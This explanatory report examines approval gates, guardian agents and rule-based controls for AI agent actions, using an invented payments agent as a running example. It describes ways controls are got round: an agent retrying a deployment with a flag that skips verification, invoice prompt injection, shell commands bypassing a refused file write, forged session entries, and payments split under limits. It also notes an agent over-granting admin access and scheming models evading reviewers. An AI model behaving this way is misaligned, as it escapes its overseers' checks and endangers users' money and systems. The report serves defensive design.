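# Human approval and guardian agents for high-impact AI actions: thresholds, bottlenecks and attack surface

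## What an approval gate is and who can decide at it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software for running commands, sending messages, changing records or moving money. The model chooses which tools to use to reach a user's goal. Companies now let agents write and deploy code, answer customers and pay suppliers. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often put a check before them. An approval gate is the point where the surrounding software holds a proposed action until it is allowed or refused. The decision can come from a fixed rule, a person, or a second AI system, known as a guardian agent.

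The worker agent is the agent that does the task and whose actions the gate holds. An action here means one step with an effect outside the model, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment.

### From proposal to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, which engineers call the harness, feeds it information and carries out the actions specified in its output. In the basic cycle that *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model receives a view of the current state and chooses an action, the harness executes it through a tool, and the model observes the result and revises its plan. The natural place for a gate is between choosing and executing, when the action is still only a request and has not changed anything outside the program.

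Suppose a payments agent is told to settle this week's invoices. It reads an invoice, looks up the supplier's account and writes a request to the payment tool: send $1,840 to this account, with this reference. Without a gate, the harness passes the request straight to the bank. With a gate, the harness holds the request, sends it to the decider with some context, and waits. If the decider approves, the payment goes out and the worker agent gets a confirmation. If the decider refuses, the payment isn't sent, and the worker agent usually gets a reason. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, a blocked action likewise never runs, and the worker agent proposes a revised one from the same state. A refusal therefore often leads to a second attempt, which is good if the new action is safer but a problem if it is a workaround.

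Zhou and colleagues find three common patterns of human oversight. In pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before every consequential action. In post-execution review, it acts first and a person inspects the result before the work continues. With escalation triggers, it runs freely until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step, and then asks a person. Escalation means passing a proposed action to a person for decision, and the threshold is the level of risk or impact above which the gate escalates or refuses the action. For payments, post-execution review is a weak substitute for a gate, because a reviewer who finds an error may not be able to undo it once the bank has sent the money.

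A gate also has to be placed where the actions pass, because a control can evaluate only what crosses the point where it sits (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026, *guardscope*). A gateway between the harness and its tools receives each tool request in full, but code that the agent runs can bypass it by opening a network connection directly. If the payments agent also holds a bank password and can run scripts, a gate on the payment tool alone does little to reduce its blast radius, the most damage it could do with its access.

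### Three deciders

A rule-based gate applies conditions someone wrote in advance, with no model judgement. For example, it might let a payment through if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under $500, and stop it otherwise. At a human gate, a person reads the request and approves or rejects it. A guardian agent is an AI system that reviews another agent's actions and can flag them, block them or pass them on to a person.

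Working systems tend to combine these in layers. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a software framework for running agents, the first layers catch obvious violations, such as deleting a production database, without calling a language model. A model then checks the ambiguous cases, and some verdicts suspend the action until a person decides. The operator also sets one of four levels of autonomy for each kind of action: proceed, proceed and log, wait for a person's approval, or never proceed.

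Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar order in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files, and edits inside the user's own project. A second model allows or denies everything else. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If the session is unattended, the system ends the process instead. Ending the process is an example of failing closed, which means refusing an action when the check is unavailable or undecided.

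How much each layer handles depends on where developers set the boundaries between layers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, where a reviewer model checks the company's coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work without asking. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted a person at the same gate, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

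### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers speak of a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens, and of a human on the loop when the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. The practical difference is that the action waits if a person in the loop does nothing, but goes ahead if a person on the loop does nothing.

Both arrangements can exist in the same product, and users gradually move from one to the other. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these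 trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users who didn't interrupt a turn had watched it and found nothing wrong or hadn't been watching. Asking for approval of every action has its own weakness, approval fatigue, which is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine requests.

The same study covers tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A person seemed to be in the loop "in some way" in about 73% of those calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session. "In some way" is also a looser standard than requiring a person to approve each action. Still, the low share of irreversible actions suggests that a gate for those alone would delay very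 little of an agent's work.

Being on the loop works best when harm builds up slowly or can be reversed. A person watching a coding agent can stop a bad refactoring halfway through and restore the old version. With a payments agent, the person sees the transfer at about the same time as the bank, when it may be too late to stop it.

### Where the name "guardian agent" comes from

The name comes from Gartner, a consultancy that sells research and advice to corporate buyers of technology. It was in use by October 2024, when Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 40% of chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents" to track, oversee or contain what AI agents do. A release of June 2025 set out the idea more fully. In it Gartner (2025) distinguished three types:

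- **Reviewers** check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use.
- **Monitors** observe the actions of AI systems so that a person or another AI can follow up.
- **Protectors** adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is running.

Among guardian agents, only a protector can hold an action at an approval gate. A monitor is closer to a machine on the loop, and a reviewer may see only text, not actions.

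In February 2026 Gartner followed with a Market Guide for Guardian Agents, which describes a young market without ranking the sellers. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the guide at length in an article contributed by a security vendor with an interest in the subject. Gartner requires three groups of features: visibility into what each agent does, continuing evaluation of whether agents remain secure and compliant, and inspection and enforcement at runtime. An approval gate is a form of runtime enforcement, so the market category covers much more than approval gates. Gartner described deployments at that point as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

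The consultancy's June 2025 release forecast that guardian agents would make up 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. IT Brew (2026), reporting on the later guide, puts them at under 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets today and says they are expected to reach 5 to 7% by 2028. These forecasts cover spending in a market that the consultancy itself named, and they don't measure how often a guardian agent is right.

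Engineers were building much the same thing under other names. Anthropic calls the model that checks Claude Code a classifier. OpenAI's documentation for the Codex feature, *Auto-review*, uses the term "reviewer agent", although the agent's policy is in a code folder called "guardian". Cursor, another coding tool that now has such a check, uses both "auto-review" and "classifier". Some researchers have picked up Gartner's term or arrived at it independently. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for safety tests on groups of agents, includes a "guardian agent" that reads each agent's full message history and scores every new message and tool call for suspiciousness. The labels matter less than whether the system sees an action before it takes effect and whether it can stop it.

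### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The payments versions below are invented.

An *overeager* agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. It uses a password it happened to find, or deletes something that was in its way. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. A payments agent told to clear overdue invoices might also pay next month's because the funds were available. Such actions are hard to catch because they aren't hostile and look like competent work.

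In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it treats a shared system as a test copy, or pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. In practice, this differs little from overeagerness, because the remedy for both is often for the agent to ask first.

*Prompt injection* redirects an agent through instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, a file or tool output. For a payments agent, the obvious place to hide them is an invoice, in a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed.

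A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not see this in practice in the models of the time, but that it tested every new model for it.

Anthropic's position is that the same defence, blocking the action, works in all four cases. This is right about the gate's output, since a refusal stops both a fraudulent transfer and a mistaken one, but the decider's task differs a lot between cases. An honest mistake reaches the decider as an ordinary request. An overeager agent may try to get around a refusal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the verification. An attacker who writes an injection can study the check in advance and adapt to it, and a misaligned model might do something similar from the inside. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer should not count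 as protection against a scheming model, because a model that hides its intent can submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. A good result on honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well a decider handles attacks.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Any decider can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own measure:

- miss rate = harmful actions the check lets through ÷ all harmful actions it judges
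- false alarm rate = harmless actions the check stops ÷ all harmless actions it judges

Statisticians call the miss rate the false negative rate and the false alarm rate the false positive rate. Instead of the miss rate, some developers report recall, the share of harmful actions that the check catches, so a recall of 90% is a miss rate of 10%. Both rates matter, because a gate could eliminate misses by refusing every action or false alarms by allowing every action, and it would be useless either way. For a check that produces a score, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

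The rate a developer quotes depends on the denominator. The 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot are about 1% of the 720 actions that the reviewer saw, but 0.07% of all 10,000. The second figure is lower mostly because the sandbox kept most actions from reaching the reviewer. Neither figure is a false alarm rate, since some of the denials were presumably justified.

### An invented example: the payments agent

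The figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. A company's payments agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Most are look-ups and drafts that move no money, but 1,000 reach the approval gate.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions per day | 10,000 |
| Actions that reach the gate | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions among those 1,000 | 5 |
| Average loss from one harmful action | $2,000 |
| One human review | 2 minutes, $2 |

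With no check at the gate, the company loses 5 × $2,000 = $10,000 a day. Having people review the 1,000 actions costs $2,000 a day and takes 2,000 minutes, or a little over 33 hours, which is more than four people can work in eight-hour days without a break. The reviews cover their cost if they catch one of the five harmful payments. Having people review all 10,000 actions would cost $20,000 a day, twice the loss it could prevent.

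The reviewers would see 199 harmless requests for every harmful one, and that ratio affects automated checks too. Suppose a check misses 20% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it stops four harmful payments and lets one through, at a loss of $2,000. It also stops about 10 of the 995 harmless payments, so most of the 14 or so payments it holds back are legitimate, and somebody still has to release them in time to pay suppliers when they're due.

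## Which actions must wait for a person

Having people review everything the payments agent does would cost more than it saves, so someone has to decide in advance which actions must wait for approval. Designers mostly use six criteria: whether anyone can undo the action, how large a loss it could cause, whether it affects outsiders, how sensitive the data is, whether it has a legal effect on a person, and how uncertain the system is. The law determines whether a few kinds of decision must wait, but the criteria often conflict for the rest.

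### Where the criteria disagree

Much of the guidance first considers whether an action can be reversed. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advice from Amazon's cloud division to its customers, sorts actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself, takes medium-risk actions with a notification to the operator, and waits for explicit approval before actions that are high-risk or irreversible. Read literally, this means irreversibility alone is enough to require approval, so almost every email would wait for a person. So would a $4 payment to the wrong supplier, which is irreversible in practice because recovering the money would cost more than $4. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, but that is an average across many kinds of work, and the share could be close to 100% for an agent that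 answers customers.

A simpler test is whether an action changes anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites SABER (Cuadron et al., 2025), which separates actions that change something from other steps. Developers can easily apply this test because they know which of their tools write data and which only read it. But it fails for sensitive data. Reading a payroll file changes nothing, yet once the salaries are in the agent's context, the agent could send them outside the company in its next email.

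The size of the loss is the easiest criterion to write as a rule, because the amount is a field in the payment request. But a limit on single payments misses small payments that add up. An agent can spend $49,900 in a hundred payments of $499 without reaching a $500 limit, so the gate also needs a limit on the daily total.

The loss from a mistake also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the agent pays a small supplier two weeks late, the company may owe a late fee, while the supplier may be unable to pay its own staff. A company that counts only its own losses will set the approval threshold too high. Decisions about people are an extreme case. An employer that wrongly rejects a job applicant loses almost nothing at the time and could reverse the decision, but the applicant bears the loss and may never learn of the mistake.

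The four invented actions below show how far the criteria can diverge.

| Action | Reversible? | Direct loss to the company | Other concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $4 to the wrong supplier | No | $4 | None |
| Move $200,000 between the company's own accounts | Yes | Close to zero | None |
| Email a customer list to the wrong address | No | None at first | Customers' personal data |
| Reject a job applicant | Yes, if someone notices | None | Legal effect on a person |

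Of the four actions, only the email and the rejection should wait for a person. A $500 limit alone gets three wrong, because it holds the internal transfer and lets the email and the rejection through. A rule that holds only irreversible actions gets two wrong, because it holds the $4 payment and lets the rejection through.

### Why an agent's confidence is a weak trigger

Uncertainty is the hardest of the six criteria to use. Gartner guidance published by ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology outlet, lists five triggers for human review. One is a signal of uncertainty from the model or the system. Another covers subjects such as customer complaints, regulated advice and legal matters, which go to a person however confident the agent appears. The other three are an attempt by the agent to exceed its permissions, a business impact above a set limit, and a fixed sample of finished cases.

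Gartner is right not to rely on an agent's confidence alone. An agent that mixes up two suppliers with similar names will not report any doubt. An overeager agent may be correct that deleting a folder will finish the job, but the user may not have authorised the deletion. An attacker who plants new bank details in an invoice can make the agent confident by adding that the finance department has already confirmed them. A misaligned agent could falsely report high confidence.

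Even when an agent reports its confidence honestly and accurately, the figure covers only the chance of error, not the size of the loss. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of a $200,000 payment. The 0.1% chance of error gives an expected loss of $200, a hundred times the $2 cost of a review. If it is only 50% sure of a $4 payment, the expected loss is $2, the same as the cost of the review.

An agent's reported confidence is often inaccurate. A figure of 90% is useful only if the agent is right in about nine out of ten such cases. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) addresses this by using data to set the threshold at which a primary model hands over to a more cautious "Guardian", which can be another model or a human expert. The method guarantees that the long-run frequency of bad outcomes stays within a limit chosen by the operator.

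The underlying technique, conformal risk control, uses past cases with known outcomes. In its simplest form, it picks the most permissive threshold at which (failures + 1) ÷ (cases + 1) is no higher than the quota. A quota of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 past cases, even if none failed. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and attackers will try to create cases that don't.

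If an agent reports that it's unsure about an action, the gate should escalate the action to a person, because there is little reason to suspect a false report of doubt. High confidence shouldn't exempt an action that needs approval under another criterion.

### What the law requires

Few laws require a company to have a person approve what an AI system does. The oldest relevant one is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view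 and contest the decision. That intervention can come afterwards, so Article 22 doesn't always require a person to approve the decision first.

Article 22 can also apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only prepares a loan decision.

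Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses in Annex III. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds decisions to terminate employment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough.

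Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

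None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems, including the biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market at the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except those for public authorities, which have their own rule. An employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool for years without any duty under Article 14.

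California's law of September 2026 concerns a single decision: an employer may not leave a firing to AI alone.

All these rules assume that the person contributes something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) questions this, citing a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

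### What official guidance advises

Guidance covers many more actions than the law does, but companies can decline to follow it. The consensus from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes on a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which operators choose by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and it would let operators relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing them needs care, because a good record is evidence that mistakes are rare but doesn't make the next mistake less harmful, and a year without an attack is little evidence of how the agent would behave during one.

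Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user sets.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has guidelines on AI risk that urge banks and other institutions to apply controls in proportion to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, describes them in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. A second document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, has more detail on how to authorise, record and escalate an agent's actions. Pan thinks a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may call for human judgement, while assembling documents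 within tight permissions may not. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a bank how large a transfer must be to need a person's approval.

### When a review pays for itself

A payment to a supplier company falls under none of the laws above, so the business is free to choose its own threshold. Four quantities matter:

- p = the chance that the action is harmful
- r = the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is
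- L = the loss if it goes through
- c = the cost of one review

Without a review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With one, the company pays c, and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L. The review is worth having if the first amount exceeds the second total:

p × L > c + p × (1 − r) × L

which simplifies to

**p × r × L > c**

In the payments example, the chance of harm (p) is 0.5% (5 actions in 1,000), the loss from a harmful payment (L) is $2,000 and the cost of a review (c) is $2. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful payments (r), each review saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $8 on average, four times its cost. Review breaks even when the chance of harm is c ÷ (r × L), which here is 0.125%.

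If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, a rate from an actual test, the average saving falls to $1.36 and the break-even chance rises to 0.735%. The gate then loses 64 cents per review, or $640 a day, even though the agent and the payments are the same.

| Reviewer catches | Loss per harmful payment | Review pays if p is above | Average saving at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,000 | 0.125% | $8.00 |
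| 13.6% | $2,000 | 0.735% | $1.36 |
| 80% | $200,000 | 0.00125% | $800 |
| 13.6% | $200,000 | 0.00735% | $136 |

Even the weak reviewer is worth having for a $200,000 payment, and would be even if only one such payment in 13,000 were harmful. A more thorough review would also make sense, because an hour's work costing $60 would save a further $664 on average if it raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 80%.

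The formula can also set the amount above which payments wait for approval. If p is 0.5% for payments of every size and the whole payment is at risk, the limit should be $500 with the strong reviewer and about $2,940 with the weak one. A company with weaker reviewers should therefore send them fewer payments, and it has a greater need for some other check on the rest.

These limits are only as reliable as the estimates used to set them. The payments agent produces five harmful payments a day, so its owner could soon estimate p fairly well, but for a harm that occurs once in several years, p is close to a guess. The value of p also changes when attackers learn the limit and keep their invoices just below it. The catch rate r tends to fall as the queue grows. An average is also the wrong measure for a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

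Human review can cost more than the model's processing. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent, in which human oversight made up 70 to 75% of variable running costs and the model's processing 20 to 25%.

### Delay and wrongful refusal

A review has two further costs that the simple formula leaves out. Every action it covers arrives later, and some harmless ones don't go through at all. If d is the average cost of the delay, f the reviewer's false alarm rate and W the cost of a wrongful refusal, the condition becomes

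p × r × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose the delay costs 50 cents per payment, mostly in lost early-payment discounts, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless payments, at $50 each in late fees and phone calls. The right-hand side then rises from $2 to about $3.50. Using the strong reviewer still saves money, but the break-even chance of harm rises from 0.125% to about 0.22% for the strong reviewer and from 0.735% to about 1.28% for the weak one.

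A false alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested AI supervisors that could intervene while a worker agent was running, with a penalty for needless interruptions. The supervisors raised false alarms in 5 of 59 successful runs by weaker worker agents (8%) and in 16 of 90 by a stronger one built on the model Qwen (18%). These rates are per run, not per action, and human reviewers might do better or worse. But if the false alarm rate in the payments example were 8%, the costs would be about $6.50 per review, close to the $8 that the strong reviewer saves. At 18% they would be about $11.50, more than the strong reviewer saves.

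The cost of delay can decide whether an action should wait for approval. Suppose an online shop's checkout has failed, each minute costs $500 in sales, and an agent proposes to restart the server. Waiting ten minutes for approval costs $5,000. If the restart has a 5% chance of making matters worse by $1,000, the expected harm is $50, so the agent should act at once and notify someone. On a quiet night with the checkout working, little would be lost by waiting for approval of the same restart. Gartner's guidance likewise reserves advance approval for cases where a wrong action costs more than the delay.

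An approval gate also needs a rule for when no reviewer responds. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system uses a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is not to send it. In the checkout example, refusing the restart prolongs the outage, so blocking an action by default isn't always the cautious choice.

### Who triggers the escalation

Either the gate can stop the action or the worker agent can ask for help. The agent has more context because it has read the invoice and the related emails, while the gate may see only an amount and an account number. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study whether an agent can learn when to ask.

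In their model, the agent proposes an action and then chooses to "play", which means going ahead, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". Only if the agent asks and the human oversees does a check take place, which can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the action goes ahead as proposed. In the version that they test, both players receive the same reward:

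reward = − λ (if an unsafe action goes through) − c_ask (if the agent asks) − c_over (if the human oversees)

This is close to the break-even formula. If the check always works and later steps are ignored, asking is worthwhile when p × λ > c_ask + c_over. In the first experiment, λ was 50 and c_ask and c_over were each 0.1, so asking was worthwhile above a 0.4% chance of harm. A simulated agent crossed a grid along a route it had learned before the experimenters added lava. The simulated human had no information about the goal and could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had dropped from about 15% to zero, and the players were intervening in 28.2% of steps.

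Overman and Bayati also prove a more general result. Suppose the two players' interests share a common component, any gain the agent makes by changing its own behaviour raises that component by the same amount, and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Then if the agent does better by going ahead instead of asking, the human can't do worse. This is obvious when the rewards are identical, but it is difficult to give a real agent the right reward. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human's loss can reach 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future. At γ = 0.99, that is 400 times κ, so even small differences can undermine the guarantee.

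The second experiment is closer to office work. It used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tool use. In one, a user asks an assistant to place a first trade on the Binance exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human. On 30 scenarios not used in training, the agent asked the human in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones.

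Those figures are impressive, but the experimenters had decided which states were risky, and oversight in a risky state always led to a safe outcome, so r in the break-even formula was 100%. An agent trained with a reviewer who catches 13.6% would learn to ask less often, because asking would seldom help. The paper leaves tests with real human overseers to future work.

The model also gives the human no way to override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps this restriction and gives each side private information. When the agent acts without asking, it never observes whether the human would have stepped in, so an agent that rarely asks gets few chances to learn that it should have asked.

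Relying on agents to ask for approval is therefore a poor defence against those that most need checking. An overeager agent may not realise it has exceeded its authority, and an injected instruction can include an order not to ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) instead puts the human checkpoints in the application's specification, where the surrounding software, rather than the agent, enforces them. The drawback is that someone has to foresee the dangerous cases.

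The best arrangement is for the gate to set a minimum list of actions that need approval, which the agent can add to but not reduce. In the payments example, the gate would hold every payment above the limit and every change of bank details, whatever the agent reports. The agent could also ask about a $300 invoice because two suppliers have nearly the same name, a problem that no limit on the amount would catch.

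## Gates made of fixed rules

A minimum list of actions that need approval is easiest to enforce with fixed rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the request, such as a payment above $1,000 or a command that starts with "git push". The same request always produces the same result at the gate.

### How the gate decides

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, set out the usual procedure in three steps:

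1. If a deny rule matches the request, the gate refuses it.
2. If no deny rule matches but an allow rule does, the gate lets the request through.
3. If no rule matches, the gate sends the request to a reviewer.

Their reviewer is a person, but a guardian agent can also review requests that the rules don't decide. Suppose the payments agent's gate has one rule that denies payments to accounts on a fraud list and another that allows payments under $500 to approved suppliers. The gate would refuse a $300 payment to a listed account, allow one to an approved supplier, and hold one to a new supplier for review.

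OpenAI (2026) handles network access for its coding agent, Codex, in the same way. Codex may connect to OpenAI's domains but never to pastebin.com, where anyone can post text publicly, and it needs approval for unfamiliar domains.

Some gates replace the third step with a refusal. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system of the same name that blocks any request that no rule matches. This suits an agent that runs overnight with nobody to ask, but it also blocks legitimate requests that the rule-writer forgot to cover, whereas a gate with a reviewer would only send them for review.

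### Why the strictest rule should win

Two rules often match the same request. Say the company adds a rule denying payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. A $300 payment to an approved supplier with new details now matches both that rule and the rule allowing small payments. If the system applies the first matching rule in the file, the outcome depends on where someone put the new rule.

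If the strictest match wins, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and nobody can undo a prohibition by adding a permission. Mistakes also become easier to notice. Somebody complains when an unnecessary deny rule holds up a harmless payment, but money may go out for months before anyone notices an unnecessary allow rule. The drawback is that exceptions have to go inside the deny rule.

The company might prefer to have a person review changed bank details instead of refusing the payment. The three steps don't allow for this, because a request reaches a reviewer only if no rule matches, and the allow rule would pass the $300 payment first. The gate therefore needs to check "ask" rules after the deny rules and before the allow rules.

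Precedence also matters when several parties write the rules. OpenAI's administrators set requirements for Codex that users can't override. In Progent, an organisation, a developer and a user can each write a policy. The gate checks the policies in order of authority, highest first, and follows the first one with a matching rule. As intended, a user can't weaken the organisation's prohibitions. But if the organisation explicitly allows a request, the gate never checks the user's policy, so a stricter user rule has no effect. Applying the strictest result across all the policies would avoid this.

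### Spending limits, access scopes and the sandbox

Besides spending limits, a company can use access scopes, which restrict what the agent's credentials can do. For example, a bank could issue the payments agent a key that reads balances but can't send money. The bank enforces that scope, so it holds even if the agent gets around the harness. People and agents tend to grant scopes that are too wide, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch.

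A sandbox sets broader limits. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but has no network access and must ask before going outside the sandbox. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting such limits so that an outer layer contains the damage when an inner one fails. The layers run from the sandbox around the process, through restrictions on files and the network, to caps on request rates and total budget.

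Sandboxes suit coding agents because most of their work is local. They help a payments agent much less, since a payment has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

### What makes such a gate trustworthy

Operating system designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They use the term reference monitor for the mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. The security specialist James Anderson set three requirements for one: every access must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough to verify.

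*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied these requirements to coding agents and tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three failed the first requirement for files. They checked file paths in one tool but not another, so when the file tool refused to write to a protected location, the agent could write there with a shell command.

The second requirement means that the rules can't be kept in a file that the agent can edit. It also applies to the records that a gate relies on. When Li and colleagues planted a forged entry in a saved conversation and resumed the session, all three products loaded it as a message from the user. A gate that checks that record for the user's permission could therefore accept permission that the user never gave. The experiments tested whether each boundary held and did not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

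Rule-based gates have their biggest advantage over guardian agents on the third requirement. A person can read Progent's checking procedure, which is eight lines of pseudocode, in a minute, but nobody can do the same with a language model. But Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found no proof of correct enforcement in any of the 21 permission systems they surveyed. A proof would also cover only the checker, so a verified gate would still enforce a limit that somebody had set ten times too high.

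### A rule in the gate and an instruction in the prompt

A developer can also write "never pay more than $1,000" in the worker agent's prompt. Li and colleagues argue that such an instruction meets none of Anderson's requirements. The model may not follow it, text in an invoice can contradict it, and nobody can inspect a neural network and confirm that it will always follow the instruction.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents have to follow a company's written policy. In the airline version, the worker agent had the policy in its prompt, but 66.3% of its calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke one of the clauses the researchers checked. With a looser reading of one ambiguous clause, on asking the customer for confirmation, the figure was 36.8%. When a gate outside the model enforced rules drawn from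 the same policy, violations fell to 2.6%. In the retail version they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

Yu and colleagues work for Corners, the company that built the gate. Their main worker agent was a small open model with 26 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may follow a written policy much better. Still, a second, larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the airline's policy in 86.9% of such calls without the gate and in 2 of 28 with it.

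### Ten payments of $900

Payments that are each below a limit can still add up to a large loss, as the hundred payments of $499 showed. Suppose the payments agent has a limit of $1,000 per payment, and an attacker uses an invoice to get it to send ten payments of $900 to the same supplier in one day. The gate passes all ten, and the company loses $9,000. A cumulative limit helps, but it leaves gaps.

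With an added limit of $2,000 per supplier per day, the gate passes two payments, for $1,800, and holds the third because it would bring the total to $2,700. But an attacker who sends two payments a day for five days still gets $9,000. Adding a limit of $5,000 per supplier over 30 days cuts that to five payments, or $4,500. An attacker who registers as ten suppliers avoids both limits.

| Ten payments of $900 | Lost with a $1,000 limit per payment | Lost after adding $2,000 per supplier per day | Lost after adding $5,000 per supplier per 30 days |
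|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one day | $9,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| One supplier, two a day for five days | $9,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Ten suppliers, one day | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

A limit on total payments to all suppliers wouldn't help much with the case in the last row. If the company normally pays out $300,000 a day, the limit has to be higher than that, and an extra $9,000 adds only 3%.

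Cumulative limits also create false alarms. A bakery that delivers $900 of bread every day would reach the 30-day limit on its sixth delivery. Cumulative limits are also harder to build, because the gate has to keep a record of what it has already approved. If ten requests arrive together and the gate compares each with the day's total before recording any of them, all ten can pass even if their sum exceeds the limit. The gate needs to add each amount to the total when it approves the request, not when the bank confirms the payment.

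### Why rules can't read intent

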